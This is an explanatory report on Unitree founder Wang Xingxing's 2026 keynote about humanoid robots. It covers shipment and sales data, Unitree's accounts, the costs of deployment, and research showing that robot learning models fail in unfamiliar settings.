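# "From Exhibits to Products": Unitree's case for what humanoid robots still lack

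## What is Unitree, and what did its founder say in August 2026?

Unitree Robotics, a company from the Chinese city of Hangzhou, makes four-legged robots and humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs. On 20 August 2026 its founder and chief executive, Wang Xingxing, gave a keynote in Beijing titled "From Exhibits to Products: The Next Decade of the Humanoid Robot Industry". The title contrasts exhibits, which people show or study for what they can do, with products, which people buy because their work is worth the price. Wang said that humanoids cannot yet cope with unfamiliar places and objects, and that the breakthrough might take two to three years or as long as ten. In October 2026 he shortened the lower estimate to one or two years.

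### The company and the conference

Wang comes from the coastal city of Ningbo and began a mechatronics degree in Hangzhou in 2009, according to Campbell's profile in *The Robots Cometh* (2026). In his first year he built a small two-legged robot for about 200 yuan, and the experience put him off humanoids for more than a decade. In an August 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025), he said he had concluded that they were too hard to build and too hard to sell.

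Wang turned to four-legged robots. Most laboratories at the time drove theirs with bulky, expensive industrial motors. Between 2013 and 2016 he developed a cheaper design, XDog, on a research budget of 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. It took second place at a competition in Shanghai in 2015, and he used the prize money to found Unitree in August 2016, when he was 26.

The company made robot dogs, not humanoids, until 2022. That year, Wang said, customers started paying deposits for a Unitree humanoid before the company had begun to design one. Its engineers started on the H1 in early 2023 and finished it in a little over six months. The G1 followed in 2024 at a base price of 99,000 yuan and became the company's best-known machine. Unitree now ranks first in the world in robot dog shipments and second in humanoid shipments, according to the Reuters report in RTHK's *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment'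 closer for industry* (2026).

Most people in China know Unitree's robots from television. In 2025, sixteen of them danced in changing formations on the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show, and in 2026 a new group performed kung fu and backflips. Less than a month after the 2025 show, Wang sat in the front row at a meeting of entrepreneurs hosted by Xi Jinping (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*).

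Wang spoke at the World Robot Conference, a trade fair with a programme of talks. In 2026 it ran for five days in a development zone on the edge of Beijing and recorded 557,000 visits, about twice as many as the year before, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). It opened on Wednesday 19 August. Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai the same day, making it the first humanoid maker on China's domestic stock market, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The shares closed 460% above the offer price, the price at which Unitree sold new shares before trading began.

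Wang gave his keynote the next morning as the first speaker of the day. Georg Stieler, who heads automation at a robotics consultancy, told Reuters that Wang was "notably sober about current capabilities", in contrast to the mood of the week.

### The argument in six steps

Much of the speech was a tour of machines and videos. The fullest record of it is the transcript in 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (2026), from a technology channel of the Chinese portal NetEase. Without the tour, the argument goes like this:

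1. Robots perform well on stage. Wang began with the kung fu routine, for which Unitree recorded several dozen traditional moves and trained its robots on them, and with a February show at Beijing's Temple of Heaven. Later he came to "Superman", a prototype about three months in the making. Unitree puts its top speed at 12.66 metres per second, according to TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026), which is faster than any human sprinter.

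2. Unitree tests robots in factories but has not deployed them widely. It has worked with carmakers since 2024 and runs trials in its own plants, and most of its AI staff work on getting robots to do jobs in factories or homes. The robots manage simple assembly. They are slower at it than people, and engineers have to retrain them for every new task.

3. The robots do not generalise. Generalisation means succeeding with objects, places and tasks that were not in the training data. With enough data from one fixed setting, Wang said, a robot's success rate can approach 100%. A slightly different object or room brings it down steeply. He called this the biggest bottleneck in the world for the field.

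4. The cause is poor alignment between model and robot. Wang means by this how closely a model's inputs and outputs match what the physical machine senses and does. (The word has nothing to do here with aligning AI to human values.) A robot reaching for an object gets the broad movement right and then misses in the last few centimetres, or even millimetres. Language models escape the problem, in his account, because text enters and leaves them as exact digital code, whereas a robot loses a little accuracy with every sensor reading and every movement.

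5. The breakthrough may take two to three years, or five to ten. Wang calls it the "ChatGPT moment", the point at which general-purpose robots become useful enough to spread quickly. His test is that in about 80% of unfamiliar settings a robot should complete about 80% of the tasks that people give it by voice or text.

6. AI can speed up the development of robots. Unitree proposes a cycle, the self-evolution loop, in which an AI system searches the research literature, writes control code, trains the robot in simulation and tries the result on a real machine. AI and people then score the attempt, and the scores go back to the system for the next round.

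These steps are not equally well supported. Wang knows from his own factories that the robots are slow and need retraining. Poor alignment is his explanation, and an engineer could agree that these problems exist but dispute their cause. The loop is a plan. His slide labelled it "pre-research", and he had first spoken of it in public only the day before, at the lunch after the listing, according to 雷峰网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026), an edited transcript from the technology site Leiphone.

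The forecast is even looser. Wang gave it before he discussed alignment, so its numbers are not based on any estimate of how long the last few centimetres will take to fix. He said only that the field was bound to solve that problem within the next few years.

Wang ended optimistically. He said that robots are improving much faster, with AI advancing so quickly and the whole world paying attention, and that progress may exceed current estimates. This partly undercut the range he had given earlier in the talk. The remarks appear in *王兴兴：机器人的进化速度正在大幅提升，未来可能超出预估* (杨, 2026), a report that draws on China News Service.

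Less than eight weeks later he revised his forecast. On 12 October, at an industrial fair in Shanghai, he said that Unitree had tried OpenAI's new general-purpose model GPT-6 on its robots with good results, and that the turning point could come within one or two years "if fast" (黄, 2026, *宇树王兴兴，最新发声*). This changed his most optimistic figure (虎嗅, 2026, *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人*). He gave no new estimate for the slow case, and he repeated that generalisation and efficiency both had to improve before large-scale use.

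### The technical terms

The Chinese robot industry usually calls its field embodied intelligence, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. In one of Wang's videos, he asks a robot how many boxes of medicine it can see, and it answers that there are three, one red, one blue and one yellow. A chatbot with a camera could do the same. He also asks the robot to move a box up from a lower shelf, which takes embodied intelligence because the robot has to find the box, grasp it and put it down somewhere else without dropping it.

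Engineers have two main ways of building the AI for such a job. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It learns from images, each paired with the movement a robot made at that moment. A world model predicts what will happen next, often as video, and a robot can use the prediction to choose or learn its actions. In 2025, Wang described Unitree's world model, which the company trained to generate a video of a robot doing a task and then used to control a real robot.

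*2026世界机器人大会 专题* (吴, 路 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang He, the founder of the rival firm Galbot, described the trade-off at the same Beijing forum. A VLA can learn only from data with action labels, which is much scarcer than ordinary video. A world model can learn from ordinary video, but this doesn't teach it how many degrees each joint should turn. Galbot is trying to combine the two approaches. Wang Xingxing leans towards world models. In 2025 he called VLAs simplistic and thought the video approach might succeed sooner, though it needs a lot of computing power.

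An end-to-end model uses one network to turn sensor input into movement, without separate hand-designed stages. In the more common arrangement, according to 虎嗅, a large general model interprets the instruction and breaks up the task, and a specialised robot model carries out each part. Unitree's end-to-end showpiece is a robot that tidies a meeting room after people have disarranged it however they like. A single network switches among the seven or eight different jobs involved. Wang admitted that the robot is slow and not very smooth, because the network has to recompute at every step.

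He also uses the term loosely. Another demonstration he put under the same heading shows a robot walking and raising its arms on spoken command. One stage recognises the speech, a remote server generates the motion, and another stage checks it before the robot moves. The process takes several seconds, and the same sentence can produce slightly different movements on different days.

For a stage dance, Unitree instead collects the motions beforehand and trains the robot to reproduce them in a fixed sequence that nobody can adjust or interrupt once it starts. Wang said this in 2025 and called the method an older generation of technology. A televised backflip is therefore weak evidence that a robot can handle a messy meeting room, even when the same model is used for both.

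Simulation is practice inside a computer program that imitates physics. A virtual robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything, which suits reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves through trial and error, guided by a score. But simulated friction and contact never exactly match reality, so skills learned in simulation often work less well on a physical robot. The remedy is real-robot data, which consists of recordings of physical robots acting.

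Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robotics company Sharpa, explained in *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (胡, 2026) how the kinds of data build on one another. Recordings of people at work come first, since a humanoid's body resembles a human one. Simulation then produces more examples and lets the robot experiment, and data from real machines corrects the simulation's errors.

Wang proposed a similar approach in his August speech, using a large amount of general data for pre-training, the first and broadest round of learning, and a smaller amount of real-robot data to fit the model to the physical world. He said the amount of good data determines the amount of AI. A year earlier, he had told the same conference that the industry worried too much about data and too little about model design.

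### How reliable the transcripts are

The only sources for what Wang said are press transcripts and reports. NetEase's 网易智能 published its version within hours, and Leiphone's 雷峰网 published an edited version with headings on 7 September. The two match closely on the argument, often sentence by sentence, and differ on small figures that don't affect it. They put the number of robots at the Temple of Heaven at 49 or 50, the weight of a new wheeled robot dog at 20 or 25 kilograms, and the running speed of "Superman" at 12.65 or 12.66 metres per second. The company's own figure for the speed is 12.66.

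A more important disagreement is about when Unitree worked on video-based world models. In both transcripts, Wang says the company began in early 2020, found the results disappointing by the end of that year, put the work aside and took it up again in 2025. 杨 doesn't mention the 2020 work and reports that the company's AI effort gathered speed from the beginning of 2024. In his 2025 speech, Wang said Unitree had experimented with such a model "last year", which also points to 2024.

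The later date, 2024, looks more likely, though the error would then have to appear twice, in the dates given for the start and for the disappointing results. If 2020 is correct, Unitree began the work years before it became popular and then dropped it, whereas a 2024 start would mean it paused for some months and resumed as other companies were taking it up.

The Reuters account carried by RTHK differs from the transcripts in two places. Reuters names world models as Unitree's largest investment in money and staff, but in both transcripts Wang speaks of AI models in general. Reuters also reports him saying that his company is "lagging behind" in applying physical AI, but the closest passage in the transcripts is about the whole field, which he thinks has made too little use of AI in developing robots.

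Translation has also made the forecast sound more certain. In both transcripts, Wang introduces the timeframes of two to three years and five to ten years with the words "I hope". *宇树上市后，王兴兴首场公开演讲谈了具身智能ChatGPT时刻* (胡, 2026), a brief published the same morning, keeps the verb. Most of the English reports drop it and state how long the breakthrough could take. Based on the same sentence, RTHK's headline called the "ChatGPT moment" "closer", and Fortune's called it "still years" away.

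## What are humanoid robots bought for today, and why are so few doing ordinary work?

Most humanoid robots today go to laboratories, stage shows and centres that record training data. Factories and warehouses took about 18% of those shipped in the first half of 2026, and many of these were being tried out. In August, Wang described how the robots work slowly and need repeated retraining. Buyers also have to weigh price and wear, which he left out. Since July 2026, an import ban has restricted what Americans can buy.

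### Who the buyers are

The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Chinese makers AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while the American firms Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most. In the May 2026 prospectus for its share offering, Unitree puts its own number above 5,500, not counting two-armed robots on wheels.

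Unitree probably shipped some humanoids in 2025 that it had not yet booked as sales when the year ended. It sold 5,632 from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). If every robot shipped in 2025 had also been booked as a sale that year, about 130 sales would remain for 2023 and 2024, at an average of more than 800,000 yuan each, several times the price of a G1.

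Humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, including 8,400 from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, including about 9,700 from AgiBot and over 7,000 from Unitree, in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

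The two firms disagree much more about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint attributes just over 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and producing training data. Service and guidance, which includes work in shops, accounts for 19%, manufacturing for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

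Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. The gap between the two firms' figures would mostly close if Smart Analytics Global counts a robot as industrial whenever an industrial company buys it, even if the robot is then used mainly to record data. Counterpoint's narrower categories are the better guide to what the robots do.

Recording data may be the largest single use. *China's robot makers at Beijing show seek mass adoption* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an estimate by Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, that 50% to 70% of the humanoids built in 2026 could end up in "data factories", where they collect training data and do no productive work for a paying customer. The top of his range is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's split, in which data collection, stage shows and laboratories together make up about 60%. Even at 50%, the industry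 would be buying about half its own output to make later robots useful.

Most of Unitree's sales are for research, according to *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (Gordon, 2026). The company's prospectus lists universities, research institutes and technology firms as its typical customers. Unitree sells laboratories a sturdy, affordable body on which to test their own software, so the robot doesn't need to be able to tidy a kitchen already. By the end of 2025, the company had not installed its own general robot model in its products at scale, although it had fitted the G1 with a language model.

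Performing in a show takes even less intelligence. AgiBot's small X2 is common in China's rental market for performances, according to Counterpoint. Some buyers want a robot for company. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sells individuals a humanoid for emotional care that talks, changes its facial expression and moves its neck and hands. ABC News' *From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display* (2026) reports that it costs 168,000 yuan.

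### Unitree's accounts

These customers made Unitree profitable. Its revenue was 1.70 billion yuan in 2025, more than four times the previous year's. Humanoids brought in 52% of its core revenue, up from 28% in 2024, and robot dogs brought in 42%. Most of the rest came from components. Customers outside mainland China accounted for 44%.

Growth continued in 2026, but profits fell. The 2025 figures below come from the prospectus, and the 2026 figures come from 张 (2026), *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*. Percentages are changes from the same period a year earlier.

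| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Adjusted profit, million yuan | Research spending, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,699 (+333%) | 591 (+653%) | 145 (+107%) |
| January–September 2026 | 1,817 (+56%) | 349 (−19%) | 263 (+191%) |
| July–September 2026 | 665 (+70%) | 105 (−17%) | 127 (+250%) |

Adjusted profit leaves out one-off items. The largest was a non-cash charge of about 350 million yuan in 2025 for shares that Unitree set aside for employees. Without the adjustment, profit for the first nine months of 2026 appears to have risen by 271%, mainly because that charge lowered the 2025 figure.

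Research spending accounts for much of the fall. It was 19% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from less than 9% in 2025, and Unitree attributes the rise chiefly to AI models for its robots and the computing power to train them. Selling costs tripled to 230 million yuan over the nine months. This included promotion around the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, which Unitree's prospectus lists as one reason first-quarter profit dropped.

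Production costs also grew faster than revenue, so Unitree kept about 54% of its sales after those costs, down from about 60% a year earlier. Stocks of parts and finished goods nearly tripled between December and September. 张 reads this as preparation for higher output. Slower sales could also explain the increase, though that is less likely in a quarter when revenue rose by 70%.

The prospectus also complicates Wang's explanation for the shortage of working robots. Up to the end of 2025, Unitree had not collected real-robot data or trained robots in factories on a large scale. It said this was because the industry had not yet settled on a technical route or a source of data. Unitree's small presence in factories is therefore partly a choice, which it has recently moved to reverse. It planned to spend 2.02 billion yuan from the share sale on AI models, about fourteen times its research spending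 in 2025.

### Robots already at work

Companies use "deployment" to mean several things. In a pilot, a customer tries a few robots, often with the maker's engineers standing by. An order commits the customer to buy, but the robots may not have arrived or may not yet work well. The strongest evidence that the robots are useful is continuous paid work, in which a customer keeps them running and orders more.

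*China's humanoid robot boom part III* (Lucia, 2026) reports that China's deployments include purchases, preorders and pilots, but that large repeat orders remain limited. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, told Lucia that the signs to look for are repeat orders and how long a customer takes to recover the cost. The table shows how far five Chinese makers had come by August 2026. Its shipment figures are Counterpoint's totals for each company, which are larger than the number of robots at the sites listed.

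| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 9,700 | Production lines for consumer electronics and car parts | Groups of robots on partners' lines |
| Unitree | More than 7,000 | Simple assembly | Trials, including in its own plants |
| Galbot | More than 1,100 | Pharmacies; battery production | Pharmacies in service; battery line tested in March |
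| UBTECH | About 1,000 | Car and electronics factories | Robots delivered to customers |
| Robotera | Outside the top five | Parcel sorting | Shown at the Beijing conference |

UBTECH has the clearest industrial orders. Its customers are mainly carmakers and electronics manufacturers, and during 2026 it raised its shipment target for the Walker S, its factory humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. AgiBot has placed robots with the consumer-electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts supplier Joyson. Counterpoint, which reports these arrangements, doesn't give the robots' speed or how often a person has to step in, so they are better evidence of customers' interest than of productivity.

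A Robotera sales representative told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the company's parcel sorter is 85% as effective as a human worker. This is a seller's figure for a single job that changes little from hour to hour. The robot is a torso with arms on a wheeled base, so it doesn't have to balance on legs. The representative put its continuous running time at 900 to 1,000 hours. No robot battery lasts that long, so the robot must draw mains power or have its batteries swapped.

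Galbot has put its robots in pharmacies through a partnership with Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform. Counterpoint describes unstaffed pharmacies as important places for collecting training data. A robot there can serve customers and produce recordings at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of its value comes from the service alone. Counterpoint says Galbot's test at the battery maker CATL was a success, but it was only a pilot.

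The American makers are further behind in 2025 shipments. Tesla may still have an advantage, because it can use robots in its own car factories. Unitree lists this among the competitive threats in its prospectus, and notes that Tesla has announced small-scale trial production of its third-generation Optimus humanoid.

At the Beijing conference, one exhibitor used more than 30 screens to show live video of robots at work in different Chinese cities. One robot stood at a road junction in a traffic-police uniform, another was in a car dealership and another was on patrol, according to People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026), a state media report. The video is good evidence that the robots had left the exhibition hall, but not that they were useful, since a humanoid in a dealership may be there to attract visitors. Elsewhere at the show, a helper robot spent several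 minutes trying to fold a shirt and failed, according to the ABC News report.

Even a robot that usually succeeds may need someone to supervise it. Fu Sheng, who chairs the service robot company OrionStar, calls this problem "the last 1%", because a robot that succeeds 99% of the time still fails once in every hundred attempts. If such a robot handled one object every ten seconds, it would fail about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person has to correct each failure, the factory still has to pay that person, though for a different job.

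### What slow work and retraining cost

Industrial humanoids typically cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A Chinese brokerage estimated that the price would have to fall to about 160,000 yuan, including maintenance, for a robot to pay for itself within two years. Both figures come from Reuters, as cited in eWeek's *World Robot Conference Puts China's Humanoids to the Factory Test* (2026). The brokerage's estimate implies that a robot saves its owner about 80,000 yuan a year, so a robot bought at today's prices would take about four to six years to recover its cost, not counting maintenance.

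Few companies will wait that long. Morgan Stanley surveyed 94 executives in Chinese manufacturing, industry and services and published the results in November 2026. Of the executives, 82% want to recover their money within three years, and the average payback period they ask for is 26 months. The survey also found that 72% think a humanoid makes economic sense only below 100,000 yuan, up from 53% a year earlier.

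If the brokerage assumed that a robot works as fast as a person, one that works at half speed would save only 40,000 yuan a year and would have to cost no more than about 80,000 yuan to meet the same two-year target. It could still match one person's single shift by working two, provided that it doesn't break down and nobody has to watch it. Wang's complaint about speed is therefore serious, but it doesn't rule robots out in a plant that runs around the clock.

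The factory has to pay for retraining again whenever the robot's job changes. A manufacturer that makes the same part for three years can spread the cost of the engineers' time over millions of movements and perhaps dozens of robots, but a workshop that changes its products every month can't.

This is why robot companies look for repetitive work first. Yuli Zhao, the chief strategy officer of Galbot, expects demand to begin in manufacturing, warehouses and retail, where the tasks repeat and the steps are clear. But those are the jobs where conventional automation is strongest. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 65% of companies wanted a humanoid to pay off at least as well as their other automation, and a fixed robot arm can move the same part all day without legs, a head or a second hand. A humanoid's advantage is in varied work in places built for people, but today's models are weakest at that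 kind of work.

Some humanoids are already cheap. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about 174,000 yuan over the three years to 2025, based on its humanoid revenue and unit sales, and the G1's base price is just under the 100,000 yuan that most executives would accept. But the G1 is small and is bought mainly for laboratories and shows. A low price will not make it fit for factory work if the buyer still has to develop the skill it needs.

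### Obstacles outside AI

In February 2026, Wang had listed weak generalisation, low production yields for core components and a lack of standard applications as obstacles, according to TechNode. Yield is the share of parts made that are good enough to use. When many motors or gearboxes fail inspection, each usable one costs more because the manufacturer has also paid to make the rejects.

Because humanoid robots have no standard applications, each sale is a separate engineering project. A dishwasher does much the same job in every kitchen, but one buyer of humanoids may want boxes moved and another may want cables plugged in. The supplier then has to work out the grippers, safety arrangements and training for each site. A more general AI model would remove only some of this work.

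Low yields do not seem to have stopped Unitree from expanding. Wang said in February that he expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids in 2026, and according to Counterpoint the company had shipped more than 7,000 by the end of June. Low yields may still help explain why full-sized industrial models cost so much.

Unitree's prospectus gave investors a longer list of shortcomings than Wang gave his audience in August. It warned that nobody had yet proved the battery life, computing speed or durability of humanoid robots in large-scale use, and it singled out dexterous hands as still limited in precision and durability. These problems matter little in a dance of a few minutes, but a factory needs a spare for any robot that stops to recharge or wears out its fingers, which raises the cost per hour of work.

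Safety rules are unsettled too. Unitree said that regulation, industry standards and public acceptance could slow sales, and Lucia points out that a widely reported accident could turn the public against the robots. A person working beside a humanoid could be hurt by its weight if it falls, as well as by the force of its arms. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 85% of executives made reliability and safety a priority, slightly more than the 80% who named return on investment.

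Many Chinese start-ups also depend on Orin chips from the American company Nvidia, while domestic suppliers develop alternatives. Unitree imports about a fifth of its materials through Chinese agents and acknowledges that tighter export controls could disrupt this supply.

The most immediate barrier is a US ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, announced it in late July 2026, citing cybersecurity and other risks to national security. The United States provided 18% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, according to Gordon, or about 300 million yuan. The Pentagon has also put the company on its list of "Chinese military companies", which it believes have ties to China's armed forces.

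The ban exempts models already on sale in the United States, so its effect should grow as Unitree replaces them. The exemption may help explain why revenue kept rising quickly in the third quarter despite the ban. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, warned that Unitree could lose valuable feedback from American customers as well as their money. That feedback matters because Unitree sells many of its robots to researchers, who find out what the robots can be made to do. American start-ups also stand to lose, since many rely on cheap Chinese robots and components.

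### Is the demand real?

In July 2026, a month before Wang's speech, analysts at the bank HSBC wrote that "the surge in shipments for robot makers could be illusionary". They thought the growth was unlikely to last another year or two without a significant improvement in AI models. Gordon quotes both remarks.

This is plausible given what is known about the buyers. A laboratory that has bought ten robots may not want another ten next year. Rental companies can saturate the market for dancing robots, and a data factory needs investors who believe its recordings will be useful. These sales are real, as Unitree's profits show, but they depend more on novelty or hopes for the future than on work the robots do now.

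Other analysts see the beginnings of lasting demand. In June 2026, Morgan Stanley's Sheng Zhong pointed to commercial trials, government support and reports from suppliers (The Next Web, 2026). The bank forecast that annual shipments in China would reach 446,000 by 2030, up from an earlier estimate of 262,000. The forecast excludes robots that makers keep for themselves but includes those they sell to data factories run by others.

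Its forecast for 2026 alone rose from 14,000 at the start of the year to 28,000 and then to 50,000. Counterpoint also expects more than 50,000 and thinks many pilots will become large deployments in the second half of the year. It predicts service and industrial uses will overtake entertainment, research and data within five years. Zhang Guibing, who heads the carmaker Chery's robotics arm, is more cautious. He told Reuters that humanoids could need about a decade to mature before adoption speeds up.

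In Morgan Stanley's November survey, 64% of companies said they might adopt humanoids within three years, up slightly from 62% in 2025. But they had pushed back their expected dates by about a year on average, and only 18% of the potential adopters were satisfied with the robots' current performance, down five percentage points. The sample is small, and the companies were reporting possible plans, not orders. Still, shipments rose fast while the companies that would put robots to ordinary work became less satisfied, as one would expect if most of the new robots were going to other buyers.

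In October, according to 张, JPMorgan instead raised its forecast for Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,600 to 111,600, citing Wang's new, shorter timeline as one reason. Because Wang sells the robots, the forecast is weak as independent evidence. Both JPMorgan and HSBC expect sales to depend on the ability of AI models, but they disagree about how soon the models will improve. If robots can handle unfamiliar tasks by 2028, the data factories will have been a sensible investment; otherwise, the laboratories and rental companies will eventually have all the robots they need.

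## Why does a robot that succeeds in one room fail in the next?

A robot that learns a job from recordings made in one room also learns details of that room, such as the height of the table and the angle of the camera. When these change, its movements miss their targets. Experiments confirm the steep drop in performance that Wang described for models trained in a single setting. The performance of the best recent models drops much less in a new room, mainly because their makers trained them in many more places. They still do worse on new tasks and can fail when the camera is moved.

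### What Wang claimed

Wang claimed that success rates can approach 100% in a fixed, well-recorded setting but drop steeply when the object or the surroundings change. In 雷峰网's transcript, he gives no figure for the drop and names no model or test.

The claim is about models trained in one fixed setting, not models trained in a hundred kitchens. It covers both new surroundings and new tasks. A robot that can put a cup in a sink may fail at a different sink, or when its owner asks it to fold a towel. Wang counts both failures as poor generalisation, but folding the towel is usually harder.

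### How a robot learns the room along with the job

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a sink. Operators first steer it through the job by remote control, perhaps hundreds of times. Each recording stores the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the operator's next movement many times a second.

Engineers then train a VLA to reproduce those movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ). Here o is the robot's sensor readings, ℓ is the instruction, a is the operator's movement and π is the probability the network gives that movement. In practice, a is a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out before it computes the next sequence.

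The training formula rewards any pattern that predicts the operator's movements, whether or not that pattern involves the cup. If the cup stood in nearly the same spot in every recording, "move the hand 40 centimetres forward" predicts those movements as well as "move the hand to the cup". If the table was always the same height, the network can learn how far to lower the hand without learning to judge height. And if operators only did one job in that scene, the instruction adds no information, so training does not teach the network to use it.

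Turning the camera causes a different problem. The network converts positions in an image into arm movements, and a slight turn of the camera puts the cup elsewhere in the image although nothing on the table has moved. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a paper on how VLAs represent movement, explains that this does so much harm because the same intention can require very different numbers in the command to the arm when the viewpoint or the arm's starting posture changes. The correct command stays the same when only the wallpaper changes.

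Errors then build up. A slightly wrong first movement takes the arm to a position where no operator put it. The next image is less like the training images, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Recordings from skilled operators make this more likely, because they show few mistakes and therefore few recoveries.

Factory robots can succeed nearly 100% of the time because engineers can bolt down the camera and present each part in a tray. A walking humanoid has a harder time because it never stops in exactly the same place twice, so its viewpoint and posture differ a little on every attempt.

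### The meeting room

Unitree's meeting-room robot, which tidies the room after people mess it up, shows what training in one place can achieve. Wang said the company collected the data and trained the robot mainly in a single meeting room, and that the robot could tolerate some disturbance.

This is a limited kind of generalisation. A memorised path would fail as soon as someone moved a chair, so the model must respond to where things are. But the table, walls, lights and probably the objects were the same ones as in the training recordings. Wang said success can approach 100% in this sort of setting, but he didn't give the robot's success rate even there. A better test would be to have the robot tidy a meeting room in another building without further training, but he described no such trial.

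Galbot gave a similar demonstration in Shanghai in July 2026, in which its robot made breakfast in a kitchen on the company's own stand. According to China Daily (2026), the robot completed every step even though spectators moved the bread, shifted the kettle and covered the cup lids with their hands. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the robot could do the same in an unfamiliar kitchen.

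Coping with disturbance and coping with a new place are separate skills. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a study of 17 robot models in simulation, tested both by making similar changes before a task began and halfway through it. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded 57% of the time when the researchers moved an object's destination before the task, but only 29% when they moved it during the task. When they changed the camera instead, the model succeeded 6% of the time if the change came before the task and 61% if it came during the task. A robot that recovers when someone pushes a cup aside may therefore still fail in a room where its camera has a different view.

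Wang blamed the robot's slowness on the need to recompute at every step. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives only weak support for the idea that this constant checking also helps the robot tolerate disturbances. The researchers varied how much of each planned run of movements a robot carried out before it took a new image. Average success was 22% when it completed the whole run, 24% when it stopped halfway and 19% when it stopped after an eighth. More frequent checks helped some models and hurt others. Unitree may therefore be able to make its robot faster without making it easier to disturb.

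### Changing one thing at a time

The standard test for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, mostly on a table. Many models score above 95%. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A high score therefore confirms only the first part of Wang's claim, that robots do well in a fixed setting.

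*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the second part on ten models by changing one feature of the task at a time. The researchers moved the camera, altered the arm's starting posture, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting or the background, blurred the images, or rearranged the objects. The model π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 94% of the time on the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 16% with the camera moved and 7% with a different starting posture, but was still nearly 80% with new lighting or a new background. The strongest models held up better, but even OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% to 60% with the camera moved and 37% with a different starting posture.

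Some robots tolerate new lighting because they have a second camera on the wrist, close to the object, where the view changes little. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. Success fell almost to zero when they blacked out both cameras.

Some of the failures look like memorisation. Zhou and colleagues tested models that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements. In a related test, Fei and colleagues kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, and success dropped nearly to zero.

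Models also failed to combine skills. One model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when Zhou and colleagues asked for both in a single instruction.

They write in their summary that success above 90% "collapses to 0.0%", but this applies to the most damaging changes, such as moving the target object. Changing an object's colour or size did less harm. After the objects moved, the newer model π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks, while π0 and OpenVLA fell to zero. A year later, in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, some of the same researchers wrote more cautiously that such failures do not by themselves prove memorisation. The cause matters little to a buyer, because a robot that reaches for the place where the bottle used to be is useless either way.

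These experiments support Wang's claim well, within its limits. The models had learned from recordings of the same few tasks in the same few scenes, and small changes caused large drops in performance. But the size of a drop depends on how far the researchers moved the camera, so no single percentage describes how badly robots generalise.

### Robots in homes they have never seen

Physical Intelligence tested the opposite approach, training in many places. For π0.5, the company collected about 400 hours of recordings from two-armed wheeled robots in about a hundred places, along with much more data from other sources. It then took the robots to three real homes absent from the training data and told them to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket.

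The robots completed most of the steps in tasks that took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. A robot with a high score could still leave part of a task for the owner to finish.

One experiment varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a control model trained in the test homes themselves, so for these tasks, training in enough different places made up for not having seen the test homes.

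The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that their own arms hid from the camera. They also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

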